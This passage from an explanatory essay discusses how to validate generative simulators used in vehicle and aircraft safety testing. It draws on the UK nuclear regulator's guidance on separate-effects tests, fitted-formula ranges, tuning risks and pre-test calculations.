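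Separate checks also greatly reduce testing. If engineers could validate the five light levels, three surface states and two stretches of runway separately and trust the simulator to combine them, the taxiing aircraft would need ten sets of tests instead of 30, or 30,000 images instead of 90,000 at 3,000 per set. The reduction is never quite that large, because factors interact. Low sun on a wet runway produces glare that neither low sun nor water produces alone, so even a physical simulator needs some combined tests.

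Comparison with real tests can therefore support both a learned generator and a physical simulator, but only for the conditions tested. Knowledge of optics can support a physical simulator between and beyond those conditions, while a generator's developer usually needs more photographs to cover untested conditions.

### What nuclear inspectors expect from computer codes

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has faced a similar problem for much longer. Nuclear safety cases rely on computer codes that predict how a reactor behaves in an accident, and nobody can cause a full-scale accident to check the prediction. ONR's *Validation of computer codes and calculation methods* (2024) is a guide for inspectors who assess these codes. It covers physics codes, but several of its rules would suit a generative model.

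Nuclear engineers use "separate effects" tests, which isolate one or a few phenomena, and "integral" tests, which let most phenomena interact. ONR expects data from both. For the taxiing aircraft, the team could vary only the light by parking the aircraft and photographing the runway from dawn to dusk, then vary only the position by moving the aircraft across the runway at midday. A full taxi run in the rain would be the integral test. Separate effects tests are most informative for a generator with physical latent variables, like that of Akinwande and colleagues, because they can show whether the input labelled as light changes only the light.

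ONR also accepts that codes use formulas fitted to measurements where the physics is too complex to derive. The validation report must give each formula's valid range and explain what prevents its use outside that range. This supports the view that learned models need no separate category, since a generator is in effect one very large fitted formula. But a generator's range is the set of scenes in its training data, which is much harder to state or enforce than the range of pressures and flow rates that a heat-transfer formula might have.

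The guide warns about several ways a code can look better than it is. Engineers may adjust a code's inputs until it reproduces an experiment, so ONR excludes that experiment from the validation. Inspectors should also watch for a selection of "comfortable" experiments and ask why the report omits others. The same question applies to a coverage test that uses only photographs from bright, dry afternoons.

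The rule about tuning matters for the coverage test, in which the team picks the latent values that best match each photograph. Picking them this way is legitimate for a proof, which covers the whole latent region, but it would be misleading for a simulator used to run tests, because engineers have to choose the latent values without seeing the photograph. A good coverage score therefore doesn't show that the generator will draw a wet runway when someone asks for one.

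ONR describes a stricter check, the "pre-test" calculation, which engineers complete before the experiment. An assessor of a generator could name a position, a time and a surface condition, and require the team to submit its generated images before anyone takes the photographs, so that the team cannot tune the generator to match them.

ONR gives only limited credit to codes that couple several kinds of physics, and expects different and independent safety arguments alongside them. A single generator that produces the scene, the weather and the camera's response has a similar weakness, because an error in one can hide an error in another.

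### Generative simulation in industry

Developers already use learned simulators. Wayve's GAIA models generate driving video that responds to the vehicle's actions, and in February 2026 Waymo announced a world model that generates camera and lidar data. Such models can create situations too rare or dangerous to stage. An authority would still need paired results from simulation and the road.

Oefinger and colleagues find that people are adopting such simulated verdicts as evidence faster than anyone is developing principles for trusting them. They write that the most recent treatment by a standards body describes world models as an emerging simulation technology but sets no criteria for accepting their results. They also report that nobody has applied the existing accreditation procedures to a generative world model. An authority may still have accepted one as a small part of a larger approval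 without this becoming public, since manufacturers don't normally publish their simulation handbooks.

Some of this evidence may become visible in the EU, because the approval certificate has to list the documents in the approval file that the authority can supply on request. If a manufacturer ever obtains approval with the help of a learned generator, the simulation handbook in that file would show which real images the authority accepted as a fair test of the generator.
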